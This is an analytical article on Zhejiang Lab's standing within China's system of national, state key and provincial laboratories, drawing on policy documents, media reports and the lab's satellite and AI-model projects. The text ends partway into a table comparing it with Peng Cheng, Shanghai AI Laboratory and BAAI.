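# Zhejiang Lab's place in China's national laboratory system

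## China's ranks of laboratories and the founding of Zhejiang Lab

Zhejiang Lab (之江实验室) is a research institute in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province on China's east coast. It works on what it calls "intelligent computing", which combines computing power, data and AI models, mainly for use in science. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba opened it in September 2017, hoping the central government would one day make it a national laboratory, the highest rank a Chinese research laboratory can hold.

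Zhejiang Lab's current status is open to dispute. One view is that it already does the work of a national institution, and another is that it is still a provincial institute without the national title. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Chinese official documents use several similar-sounding terms for research bodies, and only some refer to an official rank.

### National laboratories and their bases

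The present meaning of "national laboratory" (国家实验室) dates from 2017, when the science ministry, the finance ministry and the state planning commission issued a joint plan for reorganising the country's research bases. *我国省实验室的建设体系分析与相关建议研究* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a study of provincial laboratories, quotes the plan's definition of a national laboratory as a large research base spanning many fields that embodies the will of the state, carries out the state's missions and supports national security. The central government designates each one, and the plan's principle was to start a laboratory only once it was ready.

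The title "national laboratory" is older than its current meaning. China's first national laboratory, a synchrotron radiation facility in Hefei, dates from 1984. According to *China's State Key Laboratory System* (Weinstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the science ministry approved more than 15 new ones in 2006, but by 2021 only one of them existed, a marine science laboratory in Qingdao. The paper counts 20 national laboratories and research centres, but most belong to this older generation, so the total is a poor guide to how many institutions hold the title in its newer sense.

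Groenewegen-Lau and Laha (2023) estimate in *Controlling the Innovation Chain*, a report from the German think tank MERICS, that national laboratories employ hundreds to thousands of people. The central government supports the laboratories, and the host city may add substantial support. Shanghai provides permanent buildings, help with recruitment, and steady matching funds that the laboratories can largely manage themselves, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission. In return, the laboratories lead major state research projects, build large facilities, and head alliances of other institutions in fields such as brain-computer interfaces and drug discovery.

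Shanghai officially counts three national laboratories and, separately, two "Shanghai bases", which are sites belonging to national laboratories headquartered elsewhere. Provincial planners make the same distinction. Among the 2025 targets that Song and colleagues collected, Hubei aimed for one or two national laboratories and two or three bases, while Henan's target could be met by a single laboratory, base or branch. A province can therefore take part in the national system without having a national laboratory, and hosting a base does not make an institute a national laboratory.

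### State key laboratories

A state key laboratory (国家重点实验室) is much smaller, usually a single-discipline unit inside a university, research institute or company. The official rules, *国家重点实验室建设与运行管理办法* (2017), give the science ministry the power to approve, change and close these laboratories. Other ministries and local science departments supervise them and appoint their directors. The central budget pays into a dedicated fund for running costs, equipment and the laboratory's own research.

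The status normally goes to an existing facility that has applied for it, and the yearly funding continues as long as the laboratory passes a review every five years. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha put the total number of these laboratories at 533. Weinstein and colleagues found staffing figures for 92 of the government-run laboratories, which averaged 66 full-time employees. The largest had 205, and the smallest had 23. The smallest was the silicon materials laboratory at Zhejiang University, which co-founded Zhejiang Lab.

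Beijing has since begun moving the state key laboratories it considers useful into a successor class, "national key laboratories" (全国重点实验室), and withdrawing support from others. Although the English name may suggest otherwise, national key laboratories do not hold the top rank.

### Provincial laboratories

A provincial laboratory (省实验室) is one that a provincial government plans, approves and evaluates. A city government often organises the construction, and universities, institutes or companies supply people and equipment. Song and colleagues counted more than 100 across over 20 provinces by September 2022, of which Zhejiang Lab was the earliest. They call these laboratories a "reserve team" (预备队) for the national ones. Many provinces say openly that they want theirs to become national laboratories, or at least bases, and also expect them to help local industry. When the study appeared,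 no central document set out how provinces should run them.

Zhejiang Lab had more than 1,800 staff by the end of 2020, according to 杭州科技 (2020), the magazine of Hangzhou's science bureau. That is about 27 times the average that Weinstein and colleagues found for state key laboratories, even though Zhejiang Lab, as a provincial laboratory, is backed by a lower level of government.

Song and colleagues list expected government funding of 10 billion yuan over five years for Zhejiang Lab, and 13.5 billion in total for Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. In 2019, the science ministry, the education ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences together budgeted about 5.9 billion yuan for key laboratories and related facilities throughout the country. Zhejiang Lab's expected funding averages 2 billion yuan a year, about a third of that amount. The comparison is rough because it sets planned spending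 against yearly budgets and leaves out contributions from the hosts of state key laboratories. A large budget or staff is also not good evidence of national rank.

### Two terms that do not name a rank

Official writing about Zhejiang Lab leans on two other expressions, and much of the later argument turns on what they mean.

"National strategic science and technology force" (国家战略科技力量) refers to the institutions China relies on for its most important research. National laboratories certainly belong to it. The 2017 definition describes them this way, as does the revised science and technology progress law of 2022, according to Song and colleagues. Other writers use the term more broadly. *The PRC State & Defense Laboratory System*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, applies it to state-level laboratories in general, which would include state key laboratories with a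 few dozen staff.

The term "strategic force" describes a role. The science ministry can create or abolish a state key laboratory, whereas an institution joins the strategic force by doing work that the state depends on. Evidence that Zhejiang Lab does such work is important, but it does not establish that the lab is a national laboratory. A laboratory can also have a national job without holding that title.

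The term "new-type research and development institution" (新型研发机构) describes how an organization is run. Zhejiang Provincial Government's *浙江省人民政府办公厅关于加快建设高水平新型研发机构的若干意见* (2020), a policy paper on promoting such institutions, defines them by their mixed investors, modern management, market-style operation and flexible hiring. The province wanted 300 of them by 2022, a number that alone makes it hard to read the label as a mark of high standing. Song and colleagues add that these institutions are supposed to have no set administrative grade or fixed staffing quota, both of which most Chinese public bodies have. The label therefore exempts an institution from administrative ranking without giving it a rank of another kind.

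### The founding notice of August 2017

The Zhejiang provincial government established the lab on 21 August 2017 with a short notice, *浙江省人民政府关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017), which mentions a "network information national laboratory" (网络信息国家实验室) three times. The province gives faster progress towards such a laboratory as one reason for founding Zhejiang Lab in the opening, commits the lab to "actively compete" for the status in the statement of goals, and instructs it to lay a solid foundation for achieving that status in the last paragraph. The lab had to compete because the province could fund and staff it but could not confer the national title.

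In its notice, the province also asks the lab to become a "breakthrough-type, leading-type and platform-type" (突破型、引领型、平台型) base, using the same adjectives as the central definition of a national laboratory. Zhejiang seems to have moved slightly ahead of the central plan, which Song and colleagues credit with directly prompting the rise of provincial laboratories. That may well be right for most provinces, but the web address they cite for the plan dates its posting to 24 August, three days after Zhejiang signed its notice. Officials in Hangzhou presumably already knew the wording, or were acting on the 2016 national science plan, which had called for national laboratories in major fields.

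The research programme followed from the same ambition. The province said it had looked at the fields in which Beijing was placing national laboratories and major projects, and at its own existing strengths. It settled on five directions, all resting on big data and cloud computing:

- future network computing and systems
- general artificial intelligence (泛化人工智能, in the sense of AI that carries over to many uses)
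- information security across all kinds of devices and networks
- barrier-free sensing and interconnection
- intelligent manufacturing

The notice describes the lab's organisation as "one body, two cores, many points" (一体、双核、多点). The body is Zhejiang Lab itself, which the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba set up with joint funding. The two cores are the university and Alibaba. The points are other universities, institutes and companies, Chinese or foreign, that the lab would recruit as partners.

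The notice calls the lab a "mixed-ownership" research institution, meaning that state and private founders both have a stake, but it does not state any founder's share. A director runs the lab under a council (理事会). Song and colleagues report that in provincial laboratories generally, the council decides major questions and a provincial governor or city mayor usually chairs it. If Zhejiang Lab followed this pattern, the government would have kept strong influence over it despite the private stake.

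### The founders and the first director

The lab opened on 6 September 2017 in Hangzhou's Artificial Intelligence Town. The province promised 5 billion yuan for buildings, recruitment and running costs, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017). Lu Yongxiang, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice-chairman of the national legislature's standing committee, became head of the advisory committee. He said he believed the central government would one day name the lab a national laboratory.

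On 27 September the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai government unveiled Zhangjiang Laboratory, a laboratory spanning several disciplines that also hoped to become a national laboratory (Tang, 2017, *Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai Government Officially Unveil Zhangjiang National Laboratory*). Zhejiang Lab's founders included a strong university and a very large internet company, but no institution like the Academy.

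Alibaba's chief executive, Zhang Yong, said that a research programme codenamed "NASA" had led the company to join the new lab (Dou, 2017, *Alibaba, Zhejiang Government and Local University Open Scientific Research Lab*). Alibaba had begun the programme in March 2017 to cover machine learning, chips, the internet of things and biometric recognition. Jack Ma, Alibaba's chairman, wanted an independent research arm that would look 20 years ahead and build up core technology for a business serving two billion people.

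On 11 October 2017, five weeks after Zhejiang Lab opened, Alibaba announced that its own DAMO Academy, not the lab, would be that research arm and carry out the "NASA" programme. Alibaba also said that it would spend more than 100 billion yuan on research and development over three years, as Kankan News (2017) reported. That sum covers the whole company, so it is not directly comparable with the province's 5 billion. But it suggests that Alibaba saw Zhejiang Lab as one of several outlets for its research, and probably not the main one.

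The first director, Zhu Shiqiang, was a professor at Zhejiang University, one of the lab's two cores, and deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee. A year into the job, he told China Daily (2018) that his priorities were research, technological innovation and applying the findings, within an open and efficient system for the scientists. By then the lab's plans included centres for healthcare data and for intelligent chips, the latter with work on short-distance radar for robots. Zhu led the lab until July 2023, when the province replaced him with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, and a wide reorganisation began.

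### The provincial designation of July 2020

The founding notice described Zhejiang Lab as a new-type research institution, not as a provincial laboratory. The provincial rank came with a second notice, dated 3 July 2020. It assigned Zhejiang Lab to found the Zhejiang Provincial Lab for Intelligent Science and Technology, to research intelligent sensing, networks, computing and systems, as well as big data and blockchain, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang to build four major labs*.

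Three other laboratories received provincial status at the same time: one for systems medicine under Zhejiang University, one for the life sciences under Westlake University, and one for data science under Alibaba's DAMO Academy. Zhejiang University and Alibaba, the two "cores" of Zhejiang Lab, thus each gained a provincial laboratory of their own. Legally, the DAMO laboratory is a company, the two university-led laboratories are public institutions, and Zhejiang Lab is a public institution with mixed ownership.

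Despite the new rank, people in Hangzhou still used the higher one. In December 2020 an article in 杭州科技 stated that the city had two national laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and Westlake Laboratory. Two pages later the same article urged Hangzhou to create a national laboratory and so "break through from zero", which implies that it had none. The second version fits better with the city's proposals for its next five-year plan, also quoted in the article, which promised full support to both institutions in becoming national laboratories.

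## The case that Zhejiang Lab is already a national strategic force

People who count Zhejiang Lab among China's national strategic forces judge it by its work, and think its lack of the national title matters little if the country relies on that work. The lab's leaders and provincial and state media make similar arguments. One of the boldest versions is *从“参与者”到“引领者”* (2026), a commentary in the provincial outlet Tide News by someone who took part in founding the lab. It says that new-type research institutions once supplemented the traditional research system and are now becoming a "shock squad" (尖刀班) within the strategic force.

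The strongest evidence that Zhejiang Lab is already a national strategic force is work that the central government assigned to it or reserved for it. Launching satellites and training large models can show that a lab is good at research, but a lab can do both without the central government asking.

### Work reserved by the science ministry

In July 2022 the science ministry invited proposals in advanced computing and new software under the National Key R&D Programme (国家重点研发计划), offering 317 million yuan for 11 tasks. Nine were joint ministry–province tasks (部省联动). Teams from anywhere in mainland China could bid for these, provided Zhejiang Lab carried out at least one sub-project. The ministry repeated this condition in its list of formal requirements, so a bid that left the lab out would not have qualified.

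One of the nine tasks was an operating system that lets quantum and conventional computers share work. The ministry planned to fund a single project on it, with at most five sub-projects and ten participating institutions. Every team that applied to lead the project had to give one of the sub-projects to Zhejiang Lab, so the lab would take part whichever team won.

The sums were modest. Young scientists' projects took 12 million yuan of the total, which left about 34 million for each joint project, and teams had to raise at least the same amount from other sources. The ministry did not say how partners should divide the money. If each project's money had been split into five equal parts, the lab's guaranteed share would have been about 61 million yuan over three years, or about 1 per cent of its expected government funding over the same length of time.

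The ministry kept the condition in the 2023 call of the 国家重点研发计划, which was worth 597 million yuan, but applied it to fewer tasks, 4 of 18. One was a computing system for drones and satellites that keeps learning while in use and handles at least a gigabyte of images a second on no more than 300 watts. Another was a high-performance AI chip. The ministry had also made an earlier call for the programme in 2022, which covered 8 tasks and whose opening conditions do not mention Zhejiang Lab. Across both 2022 calls, the ministry reserved a part for the lab in at least 9 of 19 tasks, about twice the share in 2023.

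This is the best evidence for a national role. A central ministry made the lab a required partner in a national programme two years running, before the lab had launched a satellite or released GeoGPT, its model for earth scientists. But a partner with one sub-project does not lead the work. The ministry also said the 2022 joint tasks were meant to serve regional industry as well as national plans. The requirement may therefore reflect Zhejiang province's part in a joint arrangement as much as a judgement in Beijing that the work needed this lab.

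Other central assignments are harder to find. The National Astronomical Observatories, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has developed an astronomy model with the lab, and central ministries have joined the lab's training courses. Both suggest that central bodies find the lab useful, but they are weaker evidence than an order from the central government would be.

### The 2023 reorganisation

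When the ministry issued the 2022 call, Zhejiang Lab was working on many projects. Xinhua's *Zhejiang Lab launches key intelligent computing projects* (2020) lists a brain-like computer with 10 billion artificial neurons, optical chips and a large facility for machine perception. In November 2022 the lab and the China Computer Federation (CCF) invited researchers to apply to a joint fund. The CCF guide (2022) covers eight areas, including acoustics, two-legged robots and cryptography.

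The lab calls its reorganisation under Wang Jian a "second start-up" (二次创业). In *之江实验室的“二次创业”* (2026), Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, calls the lab's earlier problem "unit rigidity" (单元固化). Each of the lab's 32 research centres kept its projects, money and staff to itself, so the lab struggled to put together teams for large tasks.

After a discussion among all staff and a planning review, the lab chose to concentrate on intelligent computing, and within that on using AI to change how scientists work. It then restructured from 32 centres to 8, reappointed its managers, regrouped its staff and redistributed tasks and resources.

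Alongside the centres, the lab set up four task headquarters (总体部), one each for the computing cluster, the data hub, the science models and the satellite constellation. Each headquarters exists for one large job and draws people from several centres. The centres are permanent and keep developing the skills and tools that the headquarters use. Li Shunbin, who runs research management at the lab, describes the headquarters as doing the fighting and the centres as building up the forces.

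Command within a headquarters is also split. According to Science and Technology Daily's *浙江：高能级科创平台释放策源新动能* (2026), a chief engineer (技术总师) guides how the team divides the project into technical parts and recombines them, and an administrative head (行政总指挥) oversees how resources are allocated and deals with other departments and outside partners. This presumably spares the engineers from bargaining with each centre for staff.

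After its restructuring, the lab still lacked people who could train large models. Sun Yi, the head of human resources, said that large companies paid the best ones ten million yuan a year and that the lab could not outbid those companies. In March 2024 the lab began training its own in "seed classes" (种子班). Applicants needed only some programming ability and experience of using a large model. Participants leave their normal jobs for 45 days to six months to build one particular model, and the class ends when the model is finished. By November 2026 the lab had run 35 classes for more than 1,600 people, many from outside organisations.

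All this made the lab better prepared for the large, centrally directed projects that China expects its strategic institutions to carry out. But the lab set its direction through its own planning, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Beijing assigned the four tasks.

### The Three-Body Computing Constellation

The constellation is the new structure's showpiece. An ordinary Earth-observation satellite sends its raw images to the ground for analysis. Li Chao, the constellation's chief engineer, says in China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) that limited ground-station bandwidth lets users make effective use of less than 10 per cent of the data, and that processing may take hours or days. The Three-Body satellites carry computers and AI models, so they can analyse images in orbit and send down only the results. Laser and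 microwave links let the satellites share the work.

A single rocket carried the first 12 satellites into orbit on 14 May 2025, 287 days after the project's approval. Li says the old system, in which individual lead scientists ran their own projects, could not have managed this. Together the 12 can perform 5 quadrillion operations a second, which China Daily describes as the most of any space-computing constellation. In February 2026, after nine months of tests, the lab linked satellites in a network. By November, 17 satellites were in orbit, and the lab had tested 28 AI models on them, up from 20 in July.

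On 12 November 2025, during routine imaging, the constellation detected a fire in north-west China and marked out the flames and smoke, according to China Youth Daily's *三体计算星座* (2026). On 6 February 2026, three satellites worked together to identify frozen bodies of water. Two others carry X-ray detectors and look for gamma-ray bursts, brief and extremely bright explosions in deep space. According to 戴's *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (2026), analysis in orbit recognised bursts with 99 per cent accuracy and cut the data sent down from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes.

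Several of these reports came from the same press tour in July 2026 and rely heavily on Li Chao, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. There is little reason to doubt the launches, but the accuracy figure and the claim about the old system depend on the lab's own account.

The plan is for about 100 satellites by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032, when one should pass over any point on Earth roughly every three minutes. The constellation is well behind that pace. It gained only five satellites in the 18 months after the first launch, and it would need more than 80 others in about 13 months to reach 100 by the end of 2027. Later satellites would also need more computing power. The planned total of 1,000 quadrillion operations a second averages one quadrillion per satellite, more than twice the average of the first 12.

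Zhejiang Lab develops the satellites' computing technology and recruits others to do the rest. It does not make or own the satellites, and 26 companies took part in the first launch. One of two satellites added on 24 July 2026 carries a graphics processor from the Chinese chip company MetaX (沐曦). In Zhejiang Online's *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026), an executive at one of the partner companies called this a key step towards space for China's own AI computing industry. The other satellite carries weather models, which should produce a forecast in minutes instead of hours.

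The domestic processor most closely matches a known national aim, since the science ministry had also asked for Chinese chips in several of its joint tasks. Otherwise, the constellation mainly shows what the lab can do, because the lab started the project itself and the fire, water and weather work consists of trials. The case would be much stronger if the national weather or emergency services came to depend on the satellites.

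### The computing cluster and the 021 model

The other headquarters have worked at similar speed. The computing group took 203 days to build a cluster of 10,000 accelerator chips (specialised processors that train AI models) at the Zhejiang New-type Computing Centre. The data hub, Haina (海纳), links more than 60 petabytes of open data and over 2,000 scientific datasets.

The science model, 021, has 236 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The lab trained it from scratch to work across scientific disciplines. Shi Junhui, deputy director of the lab's earth and space science centre, made the case for such models to China Youth Daily. Language models trained on human writing learn from people's descriptions of science. Shi would train models directly on the scientific data so that they could find regularities nobody has yet described.

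These results show that the lab can assemble hardware, data and engineers on a scale few universities could match. They show much less about its national standing, because parameter counts measure size and a province or a company can pay for 10,000 chips. Use by other national institutions would be stronger evidence. There is a little of this for the astronomy model, OneAstronomy, and for Genos, a human genome model with around ten billion parameters that the lab developed with the research institute of the genomics company BGI.

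### GeoGPT and the UNESCO endorsements

GeoGPT, a set of AI tools for earth scientists, is the most widely used thing the lab has made. The lab released it openly in April 2025 at the European Geosciences Union's annual meeting. It can run on several open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. The law firm Zhong Lun, which advised on the release, said in July 2025 that over 40,000 scientists used GeoGPT. A year later, Xinhua's *探访之江实验室* (2026) gave a figure of 56,000. By November 2026 it had more than 60,000 users across 145 countries and regions. These figures don't measure how often people use GeoGPT or what they use it for.

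In July 2026 UNESCO accepted three of the lab's proposals for the International Decade of Sciences for Sustainable Development, a United Nations scheme led by UNESCO. Programmes are the highest of the scheme's three levels, above projects and activities (Fudan University, 2026). GeoGPT was accepted as one of 22 new programmes, and the other two proposals were accepted as projects. The "Olive Leaf Initiative" is to open one or two test satellites a year to users around the world, and "Decoding the Unknown" is a challenge in AI and science for young researchers.

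GeoGPT was already linked to the scheme through Deep-time Digital Earth, an international geoscience programme that UNESCO had recognised in February 2025. DDE (2025) lists GeoGPT as one of the programme's planned outputs.

The endorsements are good evidence of the lab's international standing but little evidence of its role within China, because UNESCO does not assess how much a government relies on an institution. Fudan University's programme for disaster warning in Africa is in the same group of 22, and the Tide News commentary mentions several other Chinese universities that take part in the scheme.

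However, GeoGPT does serve a national purpose, even if a diplomatic one, because the state presents it abroad as a Chinese contribution. The government's Belt and Road website carried Xinhua Silk Road's *A "Smart Key" Helps Unravel the Mysteries of Earth* (2026) under the heading "AI from China Benefits the World".

### Wang Jian's account of the lab's purpose

Much of this evidence is weaker because the lab chose the work itself. One answer comes from Wang Jian, who said in the July interview with Science and Technology Daily that building a strategic force means exploring areas where there is no consensus yet, though it does not mean doing everything. On this reasoning, a laboratory that waited for instructions would start too late to be strategic, and the constellation would count in the lab's favour because no ministry had ordered it.

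Wang applies the same thinking to results. He told Xinhua that the lab's job is to make foundation models that help researchers around the world. Asked about the constellation's uses, he said there was no hurry to settle them, since nobody foresaw the washing machine or the refrigerator when electricity was new. In his view, infrastructure is valuable because it leaves room for other people's inventions.

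This is a reasonable way to run a research institute, and it may well turn out to be right about computing in space. It is less convincing as an argument that the lab is already a strategic force, because almost any ambitious project could qualify if its usefulness can come later. Showing that the country already relies on the lab would require evidence of current users who would miss it.

The lab's leaders are more careful than some of their admirers in describing its status. Wang speaks of "building" (打造) a national strategic force. Tong Guili, the lab's Communist Party secretary, used the same verb in November 2026, when she said the lab would keep working towards such a force in intelligent computing during China's 2026–2030 plan.

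## The case that Zhejiang Lab is still a provincial laboratory

Those who still consider Zhejiang Lab a provincial laboratory judge it by its founders' aim. Zhejiang province created it in 2017 to gain national laboratory status, which it still does not have nine years later. Its satellites and large models may make it a better candidate for that status, but it remains a provincial laboratory until it receives it.

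### The outcome of the 2017 bid

The plainest statement that the lab lacks the title comes from an admirer, Zhou Guohui (周国辉). His "shock squad" commentary in Tide News, dated 26 July 2026, describes Zhejiang Lab as "not yet listed among the national laboratories" (尚未入列国家实验室). In it he recalls helping to plan and create the lab. He is very probably the Zhou Guohui who headed Zhejiang's science and technology department in November 2015, when 中国政府网 (2015), the central government's website, carried an interview with the department's head.

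Zhou had a reason to stress the missing title, since it makes the lab's success at UNESCO look more impressive. But Zhou helped plan the lab and is unlikely to be wrong about whether the bid succeeded. The words "not yet" also suggest that the title is still a goal.

Zhou adds that the lab is not part of the "national team" (国家队) in the traditional sense, because it belongs neither to the Chinese Academy of Sciences nor to the universities directly under the education ministry. This point concerns only the lab's affiliation. A laboratory outside both groups could still receive the national title, as the province was hoping in 2017.

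The official language of November 2026 fits Zhou's account. Tong Guili, the lab's party secretary, still spoke of the strategic force as something to build. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, quoted her in an article that introduces the lab as a "high-level innovation platform" (高能级科创平台) set up by the province and never calls it a national laboratory. The newspaper would have had little reason to omit that title if the lab held it. In July, Xinhua had similarly called the lab an important engine of Zhejiang's drive to become a leading centre for AI.

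### Entry into the "national laboratory system"

One official statement complicates the picture. On 12 January 2023, Governor Wang Hao reviewed the previous five years before the provincial congress. The official English version, Zhejiang Provincial Government's *Report on the Work of the Government 2023* (2023), lists among the achievements that "the Zhijiang Laboratory has been incorporated into the national laboratory system". "Zhijiang" is another spelling of the lab's Chinese name.

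The governor did not say in what capacity the lab had joined, or when. The separate list of achievements for 2022 includes 11 new national key laboratories and four new provincial ones but does not mention the lab's joining, so it may have joined before 2022.

A provincial laboratory can join the national system without becoming a national laboratory. Song and colleagues list three things it can hope to become: a national laboratory, a base of one, or a "network member" (网络成员). If Zhou is right that Zhejiang Lab does not have the national laboratory title, Wang Hao probably meant one of the other two. Either would give the lab a formal link to the top rank, which anyone who calls it purely provincial would have to explain.

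The lab nevertheless seems to have kept its provincial status. The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou adds two high-tech labs* (2022) counts it among the city's six provincial laboratories. In the sentence about the national system, the governor also credited the province with ten provincial laboratories. Song and colleagues also counted ten in Zhejiang, starting with Zhejiang Lab. If these are the same ten, the lab was in both systems at once.

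The province's plans for 2026 are inconclusive. In the work report that 浙江日报 (2026), the provincial party newspaper, printed on 22 January, the government promised to "actively compete for national laboratory bases" (积极争创国家实验室基地) and for national key laboratories. This could mean that Zhejiang has no base yet. But the province already had national key laboratories when it made this promise, so it may equally want to add to the bases it has. The government mentioned Zhejiang Lab in a different part of the report, where it promised to support the lab's science foundation model.

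The public record therefore leaves the lab's exact place in the national system open. Zhejiang could settle the question with a one-sentence statement, much as the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission publishes how many national laboratories and bases the city hosts. The province's tasks for 2026 mention only bases, although in 2017 it wanted a whole national laboratory.

### What the missing title costs

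The national plan for 2026–2030 gives a reason to think that even a lab already doing nationally important work needs the title of national laboratory. As Ji Fuxing explains in *强化国家实验室引领作用* (2026), a commentary in the national newspaper Guangming Daily, the plan gives national laboratories the leading role in the research system and supports them in heading major national projects. Ji wants a system in which national laboratories lead and national key laboratories support them, with no stated role for provincial laboratories.

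Leading a project is a larger role than carrying out the guaranteed sub-projects that Zhejiang Lab received in the science ministry's calls. But Ji also wants open competitions for urgent technologies, and a strong provincial laboratory could win some of those despite its rank.

The lab has also been at a disadvantage in recruiting, according to Sun Yi, its head of human resources. He admitted to Science and Technology Daily that it could not match leading institutes and famous universities in the projects it offered or in "hats" (帽子), the official honours given to prominent scientists. A higher rank would be more likely to help with these than with pay, since even a national laboratory might pay less than large companies.

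The lab responded by training its own people and promoting them faster. Besides the seed classes, it opened a promotion track for outstanding contributions and let staff compete for posts leading work on key technologies. Over two years, 95 young staff gained promotion this way, and many now lead research tasks or parts of them. These promotions make the lab less dependent on established researchers, but they do not show how many such researchers it failed to attract.

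### How the lab attracts staff

He Kefang of Huazhong University of Science and Technology examined recruitment more closely in *省实验室科技人才生态建构* (2024), a case study of Zhejiang Lab. The study combines published material on provincial laboratories with observation at the site and interviews. It treats the lab as an ecosystem and identifies five factors that draw scientists and engineers to it:

- research facilities
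- project funding
- the people already working there
- organisational culture
- the lab's institutional rules and working methods

The national title is not among the five factors, which gives some support to the view that it is unnecessary. But the study covers only one laboratory, with no national laboratory for comparison, so it cannot show whether a higher rank would have brought better facilities, more projects or stronger teams. It also cannot separate the factors' effects, because a well-funded laboratory tends to have good equipment and good colleagues.

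He Kefang submitted the paper in January 2024, six months into the reorganisation and two months before the first seed class. Its findings therefore mostly concern how the lab attracted people under its old structure and may apply less well to the present one.

In the study, He Kefang classes Zhejiang Lab as a provincial laboratory, but describes provincial laboratories in general as important platforms for building the country's strategic force. On that reading, the lab, like many others, can be provincial in rank and still contribute to a national aim.

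### One of many provincial laboratories

Zhejiang Lab is large, but its expected funding does not set it apart within its province. Song and colleagues list the same amount for the Liangzhu, Westlake and Hupan laboratories, which gained provincial status alongside it. They list a smaller amount for three later laboratories, again the same for each. These round, matching sums look more like standard commitments to each group of laboratories than budgets based on their research plans.

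| Laboratory | Expected government funding |
|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | 10 billion yuan over 5 years |
| Liangzhu, Westlake and Hupan | 10 billion yuan each over 5 years |
| Oujiang | 6.8 billion yuan over 5 years |
| Donghai, Baima Lake and Tianmushan | 6 billion yuan each over 5 years |
| Yongjiang | 26 billion yuan in total |

Planned funding for the nine laboratories totals 90.8 billion yuan, of which Zhejiang Lab's share is about 11 per cent. The total is rough because the figure for Yongjiang Laboratory, a materials laboratory in Ningbo, has no stated period. Actual spending may also have differed. Still, Zhejiang's government was clearly not concentrating its funding on a single candidate for national laboratory status.

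The money came with provincial duties. When the province designated the first four laboratories in 2020, it wanted their research to strengthen its internet applications, health and new materials industries, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to build four major labs* (2020). These aims can overlap with Beijing's, but the lab has to meet both sets of expectations.

Other provinces were building laboratories at the same time. Song and colleagues counted 15 in Anhui and 10 each in Zhejiang, Guangdong, Hubei and Shandong. With more than 100 in the "reserve team" and so few national laboratories, most provincial laboratories will probably never become national ones, however well they perform.

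### What holds provincial laboratories back

Song and colleagues identify five weaknesses in the way China builds provincial laboratories. One is poor overall design. Central guidance was missing, and only a few provinces had written their own plans and rules. This weakness applies less to Zhejiang, whose science department had issued trial rules by early 2021.

Unclear responsibilities are probably a greater risk for Zhejiang Lab. A provincial laboratory is legally independent and, on paper, controls its own staff, money and research, but the institutions that build it often have not agreed on who is responsible for what or who benefits from the results. Two of Zhejiang Lab's three founders also have their own provincial laboratories to look after.

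The remaining problems concern government support, links with industry, and evaluation. Provinces readily offer land, money and recruitment schemes but pay less attention to details such as staff services and tax relief. Most laboratories have no department or staff to transfer technology to companies. Some provinces have no specific method for assessing their laboratories, and others mainly check whether a project has delivered its promised results.

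A province that assesses its candidate laboratories poorly will struggle to convince the central government that one of them is ready for national status.

Zhejiang Lab's use of large teams shows how hard it is to judge a laboratory from outside. Song and colleagues cite a 2022 article in which Chen Yuan attributes the lab's rapid progress partly to "large-corps operations" (大兵团作战), or big teams working across institutions and disciplines. A year later the lab began its reorganisation because it struggled to put such teams together, so either the praise was premature or the method had soon stopped working.

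Song and colleagues worked mainly from policy documents and earlier research, so they describe provincial laboratories as a group and do not show that each one has all five weaknesses. National laboratories have some of the same problems, so becoming one would not automatically remove these weaknesses. In *Research on the construction path of national laboratories under the new national system* (2025), Peng Wu and Gang Wu reviewed the literature and interviewed staff and partners of national laboratories. They found that the laboratories' planning, governance and evaluation were still at an exploratory stage, and they called for national legislation to define who is responsible for what.

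### Whether provincial status allows speed

Zhou turns the lack of national status into an advantage. The July 2026 commentary asks how a lab outside the "national team" could move ahead, and gives three reasons:

- Mixed ownership combines the government's direction and steady money with the flexibility of the market. Zhou thinks this avoids both bureaucratic rigidity and the reluctance of companies to pay for basic research.
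- Organised research lets the lab gather people from different centres around one large task.
- Flexible hiring lets managers choose the right people, pay them well, support them and then leave them alone.

In *新型研发机构促进成果转化的实践探索*, a study of Zhejiang's provincial laboratories, Bao, Ling and Li (2024) write that the strength of new-type institutions is their ability to combine resources from different places and turn research into products sooner. Li Chao, the constellation's chief engineer, told Science and Technology Daily that being a non-profit institution of this type helps the lab bring in partners. For example, three companies, including the chipmaker MetaX, developed one of the July 2026 satellites with Hangzhou City University.

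The argument is plausible, especially for partnerships. A company may find it easier to work with a lab that a company helped found, and provincial officials can fund a local priority without waiting for a ministry. But ownership is unlikely to explain the lab's speed over the past three years, because Zhejiang Lab had mixed ownership and provincial money from 2017, including the years when its centres could not work together. The 287-day satellite project came after the 2023 reorganisation, so the change in management is a better explanation than the lab's status.

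Zhou's point about hiring also conflicts with Sun Yi's account. A lab that pays people well enough to leave them alone should be able to compete with large companies for the best model builders. The seed classes suggest that the lab's real advantage was its willingness to give inexperienced people important work.

Zhou regards the model as unfinished. In the commentary, Zhou raises two questions that would remain even if Beijing made the lab a national laboratory: how it can stay flexible while building lasting institutions, and how it can keep to basic research while operating in a market-like way.

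The province's founding notice for the lab combined provincial funding and mixed ownership with the bid for national laboratory status, so the province did not see them as alternatives to that status.

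## Comparison with Peng Cheng, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy

Three other government-backed institutes do work similar to Zhejiang Lab's. Peng Cheng Laboratory (鹏城实验室) very probably holds the title of national laboratory. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (北京智源研究院, BAAI) became influential without that title, and the status of Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) is unclear.

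| | Zhejiang Lab | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory | BAAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Hangzhou | Shenzhen | Shanghai | Beijing |
| Founded | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | 2018 |
| Founders or main backers | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Guangdong province, Shenzhen city | Shanghai city | Beijing city, science ministry |
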